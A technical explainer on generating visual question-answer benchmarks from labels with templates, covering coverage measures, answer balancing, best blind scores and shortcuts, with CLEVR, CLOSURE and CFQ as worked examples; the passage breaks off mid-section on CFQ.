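# Generating question-answer benchmarks from labels with templates: coverage, balance and shortcut answers

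## How labels become questions, and what coverage and balance mean

A question-answer benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score AI systems. In visual question answering, the system receives a question with a photograph, a video or a 3D scan and must answer from that material. Other benchmarks use sound recordings in the same way. People wrote the questions for some of these benchmarks by hand, but many others were generated by a program. The program inserts facts already recorded about the material into question patterns with open slots, and computes each answer from the same facts. This method is cheap and lets the maker of a benchmark control which questions occur and how often each answer is correct. But questions made from a few patterns resemble one another, so a model can learn which answer usually goes with which wording without using the picture.

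### From labels to questions

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen comes with a record that it shows a red mug, a white kettle and a brown table, and that the mug is to the left of the kettle. Each recorded fact is a label ("annotation" in many papers). A scene graph arranges labels as objects with attributes, joined by relations. Labels can come from paid annotators, from object-detection software or, if a computer rendered the image, from the file used to render it.

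A template is a question with open slots, such as "Is there a [colour] [object] [relation] the [colour] [object]?" Filling the slots with values from the kitchen's scene graph gives "Is there a red mug to the left of the white kettle?" A maker may write several wordings for one structure. A question family is all the questions generated from one structure, whatever their wording or slot values.

Each template needs a functional program, the sequence of operations that computes the answer from the labels. For the kitchen question, the program finds the kettles, keeps the white one, collects everything to its left, keeps the mugs, then keeps the red ones, and returns "yes" if any remain. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a benchmark of questions about rendered scenes, gives each question family one program pattern and an average of four wordings.

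The last step is selecting which questions to keep. Some fillings make bad questions. If the photograph shows two white kettles, for example, "the white kettle" doesn't identify either one. After discarding these, the maker usually still has far more questions than the benchmark needs. One common way to choose among them is rejection sampling, which means generating many questions and discarding some so that the rest follow a chosen distribution, such as equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The generator is the whole procedure, from labels to selected questions.

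The method has changed little in ten years. *FG-GraphBench* (2026), a test of fine visual detail, fills templates modelled on those of GQA, an earlier benchmark built on photographs. Its templates ask which entity stands in a given relation to another, whether a relation holds, whether an entity that meets certain conditions exists, and which of two spatial relations is correct. A verified scene graph determines each answer without a model. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (2025) starts from labels for material, function and physical properties, and also uses a language model to rephrase the questions for variety. Automatic checks follow, the last of which 68.3% of the question-answer pairs passed.

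Templates make it possible to build large benchmarks, and Johnson and colleagues produced nearly a million questions from 90 question families. A functional program computes each answer from the labels, so nobody has to answer the questions by hand, and the answers to two questions about the same scene cannot contradict each other. But a wrong or missing label can make an answer wrong. If the annotator overlooked the only red mug in a scene, the program answers "no" when asked whether the scene contains one. The program also lists the operations each answer requires, so a score can be split into counting, comparing, locating and so on. Someone would have to sort handwritten questions by type first.

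### Coverage

Coverage is the share of possible slot values, or of combinations of them, that the questions contain. Suppose the kitchen template allows 8 colours, 10 objects and 4 relations. Pairing each colour with each object gives 80 descriptions, so the template has 80 × 4 × 80 = 25,600 fillings.

Using every value at least once takes only ten questions, because each object slot has ten possible objects and the same questions can cover all the colours and relations. That leaves nearly all combinations untested, and a model might handle mugs and kettles separately yet fail when a question contains both. Covering every pair of slot values takes at least 100 questions, because the two object slots allow 100 pairs of objects and each question contains only one such pair.

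The template has 628 pairs of values from different slots, such as a colour with an object or a relation with a colour, and one question can cover several pairs. A standard construction covers every pair in 121 questions. Let *i* and *j* each run from 0 to 10. The five slots are then filled using the remainders of *i*, *j*, *i* + *j*, *i* + 2*j* and *i* + 3*j* after division by 11. Any two of these remainders determine *i* and *j*, so each pair of numbers appears exactly once in any two slots. If a slot has fewer than eleven values, any permitted value can replace the surplus numbers.

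The minimum climbs quickly as more slots have to vary together:

| Slots considered together | Questions needed, at least | Share of all 25,600 fillings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 800 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6,400 | 25% |
| 5 | 25,600 | 100% |

Software testers know this as t-way coverage, where t is the number of inputs considered together. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as a fraction:

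t-way coverage of a data set = (valid t-way combinations that appear in it) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations)

A test set that reaches 100% is a covering array. Most test sets fall short, and the percentage then depends on what one counts. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, give a small example with four tests of a program with four on-off inputs. The inputs form six pairs, each with four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. The tests contain 19 of them, or 79%. Only two of the six pairs appear in all four settings, so a stricter measure, the share of pairs covered completely, is 33%.

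Testers can usually stop at a small t because most software faults arise from interactions between relatively few inputs, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei explain in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures.

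Coverage depends on which fillings count as valid. A software tester can usually choose any inputs, but someone building a benchmark from photographs is limited to what the photographs show, and few show a purple refrigerator to the left of a green kettle. Suppose that only 6,400 of the 25,600 fillings describe something in the labelled pictures, and that the benchmark asks 5,120 of those. It then covers 80% of the fillings that the pictures allow and 20% of those that the template allows. Both figures are correct, so a coverage figure means little without its denominator. When not every combination can occur, one can also compare how often combinations appear in the training questions and in the test questions. Compound divergence, a measure introduced with the CFQ benchmark, is based on this comparison.

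A generator can ask a yes/no question about a purple refrigerator even if no picture shows one, and record "no". This covers the text, but every question about a purple refrigerator then has the same answer, so a model can learn to reply "no" from the words alone. It is safer to count the answer as one more slot, as Cody and colleagues do when they include a system's outputs among the factors to combine. Covering each pair of objects with both answers takes at least 200 questions and requires pictures in which the less likely answer is true.

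Whether t-way coverage is informative about learned models is partly an empirical question. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, its average brightness, and its position in a compressed representation that another network had learned. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of those whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training and 18% of those with at least one new pair. But when they left out the position factor, the correlation between coverage and error vanished, since rotation hardly changes loops or brightness. Coverage therefore applies only to the factors that someone recorded. A template set can cover every pair of colour and object without covering lighting or camera angle.

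A test set needs to include a faulty combination of inputs only once to expose a deterministic bug in ordinary software. But a learned model learns from repetition, so Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that simple coverage misses what matters, which is how often each combination occurs. In their pilot study, skewed frequencies in the training data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not reliably remove the effect. For a benchmark, the important frequency is how often each answer occurs for each question.

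### Balance and the best blind score

Balancing means adding or removing questions so that the answers within a chosen group appear at more similar frequencies. Its effect depends on which group is chosen.

Suppose the template "Is there a [object] on the table?" produces 200 questions, 100 about plates and 100 about shoes. The answer is "yes" for 80 of the plate questions and 20 of the shoe questions. The template as a whole is balanced, with 100 answers of each kind, so a model that always replies "yes" scores 50%. But a blind model, which receives the question without the image, can get 160 of the 200 right, or 80%, by replying "yes" to every question about plates and "no" to every question about shoes.

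No blind model can do better on these questions, and the general formula for that ceiling, the best blind score, is short:

best blind score = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(q) × max<sub>a</sub> P(a | q)

Here q runs over the question texts, P(q) is the share of the benchmark that has text q, and P(a | q) is the share of those questions whose answer is a. A blind model does best by giving the most frequent answer for each text, and the sum weights the resulting success rates by how often each text occurs. In the example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the Bayes error rate of guessing from the text.

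To lower the best blind score to 50%, the maker has to balance the answers within each context. Context A has only 20 questions with the answer "no", so 60 of its 80 "yes" questions have to go. Context B loses 60 "no" questions in the same way, which leaves 80 of the original 200 questions. In general, a balanced yes/no context has twice as many questions as it had rarer answers, so a context that splits 95 to 5 keeps a tenth of its questions. A maker who can accept a best blind score of 60% can keep 30 common answers for every 20 rare ones, and so 100 of the 200 questions. Instead of removing questions, the maker could add 60 pictures of tables without plates and 60 of tables with shoes on them, but the labelled material limits how many such pictures are available.

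Dividing questions into finer contexts can raise the best blind score but never lower it. If the questions also name the room, the answers for plates may be mostly "yes" in kitchens and mostly "no" in bathrooms, so a blind model can exploit a set that looks balanced for plates overall. In the extreme case, every question text in a finite benchmark occurs once and has a single answer, so the formula gives a best blind score of 100%, which a model could reach only by having memorised the answers. The formula is therefore useful only when applied to the distribution from which the generator draws, or to groups of similar questions, which the maker again has to choose. It also needs adjusting for numerical answers, which benchmarks often score by mean relative accuracy (MRA). MRA gives partial credit according to relative error, so the best blind guess is the number with the highest expected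 credit, which may differ from the most frequent one.

Benchmark makers tend to run a model blind and report its score. That score is a lower bound on the highest possible blind score, and can be far below it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows this with a Ukrainian examination for judges, a handwritten test with four options per item. Ovcharov removed items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer blind, seeing the options but not the question, until the model scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, still answered 51.5% of those items correctly when blind. A blind score near chance may therefore reflect the weakness of the model used.

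Many papers also report the vision-blind gap, a model's score with the visual input minus its score without it. A wide gap shows that the visual input helped the model, but the model may not have used it in the way the question was meant to test.

### Kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the question is meant to test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds. A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. For example, in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. A knowledge-based shortcut comes from what a model has learned elsewhere. For example, a model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a video can give the usual height of a refrigerator.

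Balancing can remove shortcuts based on answer frequencies while leaving those based on world knowledge. If the template "Is the [object] taller than the [object]?" is used with every pair in both orders, "yes" and "no" are equally frequent for the template, for every object and for every pair of objects. A model then gains nothing from learning answer frequencies for single words. But it can still get almost everything right if it knows how big things are, because each individual question has a fixed answer. Balancing "Is the refrigerator taller than the mug?" would require a picture of a mug at least as tall as the refrigerator. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice items correctly without the image. A smaller text-only model improved little when they trained it on part of the benchmark and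 tested it on the rest. The benchmark therefore contained few patterns that the smaller model could learn, and GPT-4o's accuracy without images probably came from knowledge it already had.

A shortcut may matter even if current models do not take it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work that a model's success with only part of the input proves that a cue exists, but not that other models rely on it. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues in effect that it is shortsighted to consider only current models. Once people treat a benchmark as a measure of progress, they optimise for it, and optimisation tends to find the easiest route to a higher score. This seems right for generated benchmarks in particular, because anyone with the templates can produce training questions with the same regularities.

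The shortcuts described so far are all in the text, so a blind model can in principle find them. Others need both the text and the image. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for these in VQA v2, a large set of handwritten questions about photographs. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer, then looked for combinations of words and objects that predict an answer at least 30% of the time. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to. It fails on a photograph that contains a racket when the question asks about the field in the background, which is a soccer field. Of roughly 1.12 million rules, about 50,000 used only words,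 77,000 used only objects, and around a million used both. Many rules overlap, so these counts exaggerate their variety, but the rules that used both words and objects were also more reliable.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) sorts shortcuts in the same data into nine types: four in the question, two in the image and three that combine the two. It introduces a separate test set for each type. Training methods designed against particular shortcuts did not help across all nine.

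A blind test cannot detect a mixed shortcut, even in principle. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) proved this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an artificial data set. They took pairs of sentences in which a model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and added a code word to each sentence. When the first sentence contains A, for example, B in the second means "follows", F means "contradicts" and D means "neither". The pairings differ for other first words, so the answer always follows from the two code words together but never from one alone. In the most extreme version, the data consist only of the nine pairs of code words. A model given one word of each pair cannot beat chance, while a model given both can get every answer right. They also found a milder case in real data, where a model given only the second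 sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence, which looks useless to a person, raised the score to 74.6%.

Template questions are prone to the same problem through their "no" answers. Suppose the kitchen template yields 100 "yes" questions and 100 "no" questions, balanced for every text so that the best blind score is 50%, but 80 of the "no" questions name an object that is absent from the picture. A model can then score 90% by checking whether both objects are present and ignoring the relation between them. The vision-blind gap would be 40 points, but it would measure object recognition instead of the spatial relations the benchmark is meant to test. *FG-GraphBench* makes its false statements by changing either the entities or the relations. A model that checks only for presence gets the changed relations wrong, because both objects are in the picture and only the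 stated relation is false, such as which side of the kettle the mug is on. Since the labels record which objects each picture contains, a benchmark maker can count before release how many questions a presence check would answer correctly.

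## CLEVR: questions about rendered scenes with complete labels

CLEVR avoids missing labels by starting from the labels instead of the pictures. A program generates a random list of objects, and the graphics software Blender renders a picture of them, so the labels include every object and its exact position. World knowledge doesn't help a model, since a cube in CLEVR is as likely to be red as any other colour. The remaining shortcuts come from the generator itself, so CLEVR is a good test of how much a careful generator can control.

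### From a scene to an answer

Every object in CLEVR is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. Each scene contains three to ten objects with random attributes and positions. The program that generates the scenes keeps objects from intersecting, leaves at least part of each one visible, and puts a small margin between their centres to make "left" and "behind" less ambiguous. The 100,000 pictures contain at least 300,000 objects, so each of the 96 kinds appears more than 3,000 times on average.

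Suppose a scene has five objects. From left to right they are a large yellow metal cylinder, a small red rubber cube, a large green metal sphere, a small blue rubber cube and a small purple metal cylinder. The functional program for "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?" has seven steps:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take every object in the scene | All five objects |
| 2 | Keep the spheres | Green sphere |
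| 3 | Check that exactly one object remains | Green sphere |
| 4 | Find everything to the left of it | Yellow cylinder, red cube |
| 5 | Keep the cubes | Red cube |
| 6 | Check that exactly one object remains | Red cube |
| 7 | Read its colour | Red |

Programs can also branch. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of counting the large things that are either cyan metal cylinders or yellow cubes. One branch collects the cylinders and the other the cubes, then the program merges the two sets, keeps the large objects and counts them. The last operation determines the question's type. CLEVR has five broad types: whether something exists, how many there are, which of two counts is larger, what attribute an object has, and whether two objects share an attribute.

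Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each of the 90 question families and paid crowdworkers to rephrase them. Synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere" add more variety. The dataset has 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. Only 17,335 of the roughly 150,000 test questions also occur in the training set, usually with a different picture, so memorising whole questions helps a model little.

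A description of one object has four slots, for size, colour, material and shape. Any slot can be left empty, as in "the red thing", so there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions. A template that links four objects by three spatial relations has 19 slots, the most in CLEVR, and about 700 billion possible fillings (324⁴ × 4³). Even if all million questions came from this one template, they would cover only about one filling in 700,000. CLEVR therefore covers single values and small combinations well but leaves out almost all large ones. Later benchmarks such as CFQ address this with measures of their own.

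### Discarding bad questions

Most fillings make no sense for a given scene. A question is ill-posed if one of its descriptions does not match exactly one object. "What colour is the thing left of the sphere?" is ill-posed in the five-object scene because two things are to the left of the sphere. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary. "What colour is the large cylinder left of the sphere?" has a definite answer, but the scene contains only one large cylinder, so a model can ignore the sphere, which makes the question easier than it looks.

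Johnson and colleagues used a depth-first search to fill the slots one at a time, abandoning a partial question as soon as the scene ruled it out. With hundreds of billions of possible fillings, a program that filled the slots at random and threw away ill-posed or degenerate questions would spend nearly all its time on rejects.

In the template behind the question about the cube, the target object, whose colour is asked for, has 36 possible descriptions because its colour slot must stay empty. With 4 relations and 324 descriptions of the reference object, the template has 36 × 4 × 324 = 46,656 fillings. If the search begins with the reference object's colour and tries cyan, it can skip 36 × 4 × 36 = 5,184 fillings, because nothing in the scene is cyan. The scene has no brown or grey objects either, so three checks remove a third of all fillings. If the search then selects the green sphere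 and "left", only the yellow cylinder and the red cube remain as candidates, and the description of the target must fit only one of them and be ambiguous without the sphere.

CLEVR's code applies its check for degenerate questions only to spatial relations, according to *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up test built with the same code. A question about "the sphere that is the same size as the yellow cylinder" can therefore occur in a scene with only one sphere, where the size comparison isn't needed to identify it.

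Anyone who knows the rules can also infer facts about the scene from the question. For example, "the cube left of the sphere" implies that the scene contains exactly one sphere and at least two cubes. Eiter and colleagues use this kind of inference to correct mistakes in vision. Their system keeps several guesses about each object and rejects any combination under which the question would have no answer. If it first takes a red cylinder for a blue one, the question "What shape is the red object?" would have no answer, so the system revises its guess and answers "cylinder". The answer is right, but part of the evidence for it came from the way the generator selects questions.

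The final step uses rejection sampling to make the answers within each question family approximately equally frequent. This works for most question types but is difficult for counting questions. Among six random objects, the number of red ones is 0 in 45% of scenes, 1 in 38%, 2 in 14%, 3 in 2.6%, and 4 or more in only 0.3%. To make all answers from 0 to 10 equally common, the program would have to discard almost every question it generates. Johnson and colleagues therefore made the distribution more even without requiring equal frequencies, and answers of 4 or more remain rare. Bahdanau and colleagues also found that, because of a detail in the code, questions that combine "or" with a spatial phrase never have the answer 0.

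### What a blind model can still learn

Johnson and colleagues tested two blind models. One always gives the most frequent training answer for the question's type. The other is a neural network (an LSTM, which reads the question word by word) trained on the questions and answers without the pictures. Suarez, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2018), in *DDRprog*, list accuracies for these and for several models that see the picture:

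| Accuracy (%) | Existence | Counting | Comparing counts | Attributes | Comparing attributes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer, blind | 50.2 | 34.6 | 51.1 | 36.9 | 51.2 | 42.1 |
| Question-only network, blind | 61.8 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 36.5 | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| Attention network, sees picture | 68.4 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 69.8 |
| Humans | 96.6 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
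| FiLM, sees picture | 99.2 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| DDRprog, sees picture | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.3 |

Balancing kept the question-only network at chance on questions about attributes. Random guessing correctly answers 50% of the questions about size and material, 33.3% of those about shape and 12.5% of those about colour. The average is 36.5%, the same as the network's score. The network also stayed at chance on questions about whether two objects share an attribute.

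On existence questions the network did better than chance, with 61.8% in this table and about 60% in the original paper. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the description reveals the answer. Arithmetic supports this, because each word added to the description makes "no" more likely. Among six random objects, the probability that at least one is red is 1 − (7/8)⁶ = 0.55, and the probability that at least one is a red cube is 1 − (23/24)⁶ = 0.23. The probability falls to 0.12 for a red rubber cube and 0.06 for a small red rubber cube.

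Balancing the family as a whole doesn't remove this pattern. Suppose a family starts with equal numbers of short questions, which name a colour, and long questions, which name a colour and a shape, all asked of scenes with six objects. Before balancing, 39% of the answers are "yes". Rejection sampling discards "no" questions until the two answers are equally common. Of the remaining questions, 66% of the short ones have the answer "yes" and 69% of the long ones have the answer "no". The best blind score is then 67%, even though the family is balanced. This example shows how a leak of the observed size can arise, but the figure is only an illustration because the real generator mixes more lengths and adds relations.

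Always guessing the most common answer gets 35% of counting questions right, because small numbers dominate the answers. It would get 9% if all eleven answers were equally common. The question-only network gained another eight points, presumably because longer descriptions match fewer objects.

The largest leak is in questions that compare counts, where the blind network reached 70%. A random scene with six objects has fewer red things than cubes with probability 0.71, and more with probability 0.10. A model can therefore do well by assuming that the more narrowly described set is smaller. The attention network, which also received the image, scored 67.7% on these questions, slightly below the blind network. It beat the blind network by 23 points overall, mostly because of a 51-point lead on attribute questions.

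The generator could have avoided much of this by balancing the answers separately for each number of filled slots. This is easier with rendered scenes than with GQA's photographs, because the program can place a small red rubber cube in as many pictures as necessary.

Accuracy on CLEVR-style questions means little without the blind score, because a model that sees only the question already scores well above zero. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) adapted the CLEVR generator to other rendered scenes and compared 15 ways of representing pictures. They also trained a question-only baseline for each data set. On scenes from CLEVR and from a variant with more realistic textures, several of the models that received the picture did only slightly better than this baseline.

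### Shortcuts that use the picture

Some questions can be answered from the image with a shortcut, even though every word in them is necessary. In the five-object scene, "What material is the cube left of the sphere?" is neither ill-posed nor degenerate, because there are two cubes and only the reference to the sphere tells them apart. But both cubes are rubber, so a model can answer correctly without working out which cube is meant.

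The effective question is Johnson and colleagues' term for the shortest version of a program that still gives the same answer. They find it by removing steps from the beginning of the program and running the rest on the whole scene. If several objects remain where the original program required one, the shortened program collects the answers for all of them. The material question can lose the steps for the sphere and the relation, leaving a program that looks up the material of every cube. The result is still "rubber", so four of the seven steps are enough. Also removing the step that keeps only the cubes would give both rubber and metal, so the pruning stops there. The corresponding question about colour can't lose any steps, since one cube is red and the other blue.

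This shortcut works more often for attributes with few values. Two random cubes have the same material half the time and the same colour an eighth of the time. A model that ignores the relation and picks one of two cubes at random is right on 75% of questions about material and 56% of questions about colour, compared with 50% and 12.5% for blind guessing. Johnson and colleagues found that accuracy on attribute questions was unrelated to the number of steps in the full program, but fell for all models as the effective question grew longer. The number of steps in a template is thus a poor guide to how much reasoning its questions need.

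Another shortcut replaces relative position with absolute position. The red cube is to the left of the sphere, but it is also the only cube in the left half of the image, so a model that treats "left of the sphere" as "in the left half" gets the right answer. It would fail if the whole group were in the left half, because both cubes would qualify. Such questions are easy to identify by rerunning the functional program with the "left" operation changed to return everything in the left half of the image, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

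When Johnson and colleagues excluded the questions that this substitute could answer, the attention network did significantly worse on attribute questions with spatial relations. No model that saw the picture beat the question-only network on counting questions or the fixed guess on existence questions, so the models of 2016 had apparently not learned what "left of" means.

Absolute position doesn't help with a phrase such as "the same size as the sphere". This may be one reason the attention network answered 93% of attribute questions with a single spatial relation correctly, but only 78% of those with a single same-attribute relation. Johnson and colleagues instead suggest that same-attribute questions are harder because a model has to keep one object's attribute in memory while it searches for another object. The two explanations are compatible, and the accuracies alone can't show whether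 one or both are right.

### Swapping the colours

Shape and colour are independent in the standard CLEVR scenes, but Johnson and colleagues also built a version in which they are correlated. In the training pictures, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In a second set of test pictures, the cubes and cylinders swapped colours. Spheres came in all eight colours throughout.

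The training pictures include every colour and every shape, but only 16 of the 24 pairs of colour and shape (67%). The attention network named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly in 85% of cases when the test pictures followed the training pattern, and in 51% after the swap. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours. A model that had learned the pattern as a strict rule would have scored 0% after the swap, because every correct answer broke the rule. Shape therefore influenced the network's colour answers but did not fully determine them. On questions about the material of the same objects, its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, while the other models showed no drop.

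When the question says only "thing", a model needs the picture to use this shortcut, so a blind test would miss it. An ordinary test set with the same colours as the training pictures would miss it too. The problem also persisted in later models. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, many models with nearly perfect scores on standard CLEVR still lost substantial accuracy after the colour swap. Later training methods reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

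### CLEVR solved, and CLOSURE

By 2018 several models had passed the human score of 92.6%, which came from a majority vote of three crowdworkers on each of 5,500 questions. FiLM, which uses the question to adjust the layers of an image-recognition network, reached 97.6%. Suarez and colleagues trained DDRprog on CLEVR's functional programs as well as its answers, and it reached 98.3%. NS-VQA, which reached 99.8%, came closest to reversing the generator. It translates the picture into a scene graph and the question into a functional program, then runs the program. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a system with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on the benchmark and fail outside it.

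Bahdanau and colleagues tested how far these abilities extended within CLEVR's scenes. CLEVR contains phrases like "the cylinder that is the same size as the blue cube" and questions about whether two objects have the same material, but no question family combines them. The question "Is the cylinder that is the same size as the blue cube made of the same material as the sphere?" therefore never occurs. They built a test set called CLOSURE by writing seven templates for such combinations and generating 3,600 questions from each, using CLEVR's pictures.

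For each template they also measured accuracy on the most similar questions that CLEVR does contain. The table gives their results for MAC, a network that attends to the picture in several rounds, and for NS-VQA, which scored 100% on all the similar CLEVR questions:

| New combination | MAC, similar CLEVR questions (%) | MAC, CLOSURE (%) | MAC after 36 examples (%) | NS-VQA, CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
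| "Same size as" a thing described by position | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Position relative to a "same size as" thing | 98.8 | 76.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Comparing a "same size as" thing with a simply described one | 99.2 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 96.1 |
| Comparing a "same size as" thing with one described by position | 98.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 95.4 |
| Position "and" same size | 98.9 | 63.7 | 93.0 | 33.3 |
| Simple description "or" same size | 95.3 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 69.5 |
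| Position "or" same size | 91.6 | 70.4 | 88.4 | 50.4 |

("Size" stands for any of the four attributes.) MAC lost between 20 and 35 points on six of the seven tests. Its scores on the two comparison tests are worse than they look, because the questions are yes/no and guessing gets about 50%. NS-VQA handled the comparisons well but did poorly on "and" and "or". The only part of it that learns from data in these experiments is the translation from question to program, so its errors came from that step. It had learned to translate the sentences CLEVR contains, and it often produced a wrong program for a new arrangement of the same words. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the simpler "or" questions, the standard deviation of NS-VQA's accuracy was 28 points, even though every run was nearly perfect on CLEVR.

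Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a network that assembles a separate module for each operation in the program, a design meant to let operations be recombined freely. Even when given the correct program, it scored 64.9% on the "and" questions, compared with 99% on the similar CLEVR questions. A redesigned version whose modules pass on less information reached 86.3%.

The last experiment added 36 examples from each of the seven templates to the training data, for a total of 252 questions, each repeated 300 times. When the examples included their programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on every test. Without the programs, it still reached only 51% on the "and" questions because its search never found the right program. MAC improved on all the tests it had failed, but remained well short on comparisons. A few dozen examples can teach a model a missing combination, so a test of recombination can become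 worthless once its templates are public.

### Recent models on CLEVR-style questions

Standard CLEVR is now easy even for small general-purpose models. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 500 validation questions. The model scored 97.4% before any special training and up to 98.6% after reinforcement learning on 10,000 CLEVR examples, a difference of six questions. The scoring was lenient because a response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, even inside another word, as "no" does in "not" and "another". CLEVR has been public since 2016, so its questions may be in such models' training data.

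Scores on newly generated questions vary much more. For *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own templates for CLEVR scenes and tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 80% to 100% of the existence questions correctly, but 21% to 55% of the questions about spatial relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 100% on existence, 98.7% on counting and 44.6% on relations.

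These numbers probably understate what the models can do. Scoring covered only the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of each answer, which cut off many of the longer ones, and the Gemini models were set to do little or no reasoning before answering. The relation score is also based on only 56 questions. A smaller Gemini model scored 55% on them, against 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the format of the answers mattered as much as spatial ability.

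There were so few relation questions because most of the original 150 were faulty. An audit against the scene graphs found that 70 referred to an object that was not unique and another 24 had more than one correct answer. Across all four question types, the audit flagged 138 of 600 questions, including 21 existence questions whose recorded answer contradicted the scene. The labels were the same complete ones that CLEVR uses. The new generator also had a validity check, but it let through many of the ill-posed questions that a stricter check would have stopped.

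Combining official questions also reveals weaknesses that single questions miss. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired CLEVR counting questions about the same picture and asked which count was larger, what their difference was, or what their sum was. On about 34,000 such questions, two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-O-7B, scored 37.5% and 32.4%. When given the true counts as text, they scored 94.5% and 99.0%, so they could usually do the arithmetic.

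Counting was part of the difficulty. Qwen got both counts right for 56.3% of the questions, or about 75% per count if the errors are independent. That per-count accuracy is far below its 98.7% on the counting questions of *VLM-UQBench*, which filter objects only by attributes. The official CLEVR questions can also involve spatial relations, shared attributes and "or".

Poor counting explains only some of the errors. For 46% of Qwen's wrong final answers, the model had reported both counts correctly in a separate test and could also solve the problem when given the true counts. For Molmo the share was 18%. Fine-tuning the models to write down the counts before answering fixed more than 90% of these failures, in the CLEVR questions and in similar ones about charts. When a model has to answer immediately, a low score may therefore reflect the missing intermediate step more than poor vision.

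Letting a model write a program is another way to make the steps explicit, but it only works if the program has data to compute from. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) shows two failures on CLEVR questions. In one, the model counted incorrectly in the program's comments and hard-coded those counts, so running the program added nothing. In the other, it wrote image-processing code that tried to open a file that did not exist. The paper's method has the model first record the relevant objects, attributes and relations in a structured list, then write a program that computes the answer from the list. This method answered both questions correctly. The program's answer is still only as reliable as the list, which the model has to extract from the picture, whereas CLEVR's generator had the list before it rendered the picture.

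## CFQ and Task Me Anything: coverage when not every combination can be asked

CLEVR leaves out almost all large combinations, and choosing its questions differently would not change that. If a generator can apply its rules any number of times, as in "the art director of the film's prequel's sequel", the number of possible questions is infinite, and any finite list covers 0% of them. CFQ deals with this by dividing a fixed list of questions so that the test set contains combinations that the training set lacks. Task Me Anything generates questions on request and predicts how a model would do on questions it has not been asked.

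### How CFQ makes its questions

CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) contains 239,357 English questions and no pictures. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated the questions from Freebase, a public database of facts about people, films and companies. A model receives a question such as "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for names, and must translate it into a database query that finds the answer. The translation counts as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded query. The facts in Freebase are the labels, and the query is the functional program.

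The generator has 443 rules. Of these, 211 build English phrases and represent their meanings, 17 transform the meanings, 21 turn them into queries, and 194 supply background knowledge, such as which Freebase property stands for directing a film. The generator applies rules at random to produce a question with placeholders instead of names. It then runs the question's query on Freebase to find names that fit, and discards the question if there are none. For a yes/no question, it also swaps in names from another match to make a version with the answer "no", then keeps one of the two versions at random.

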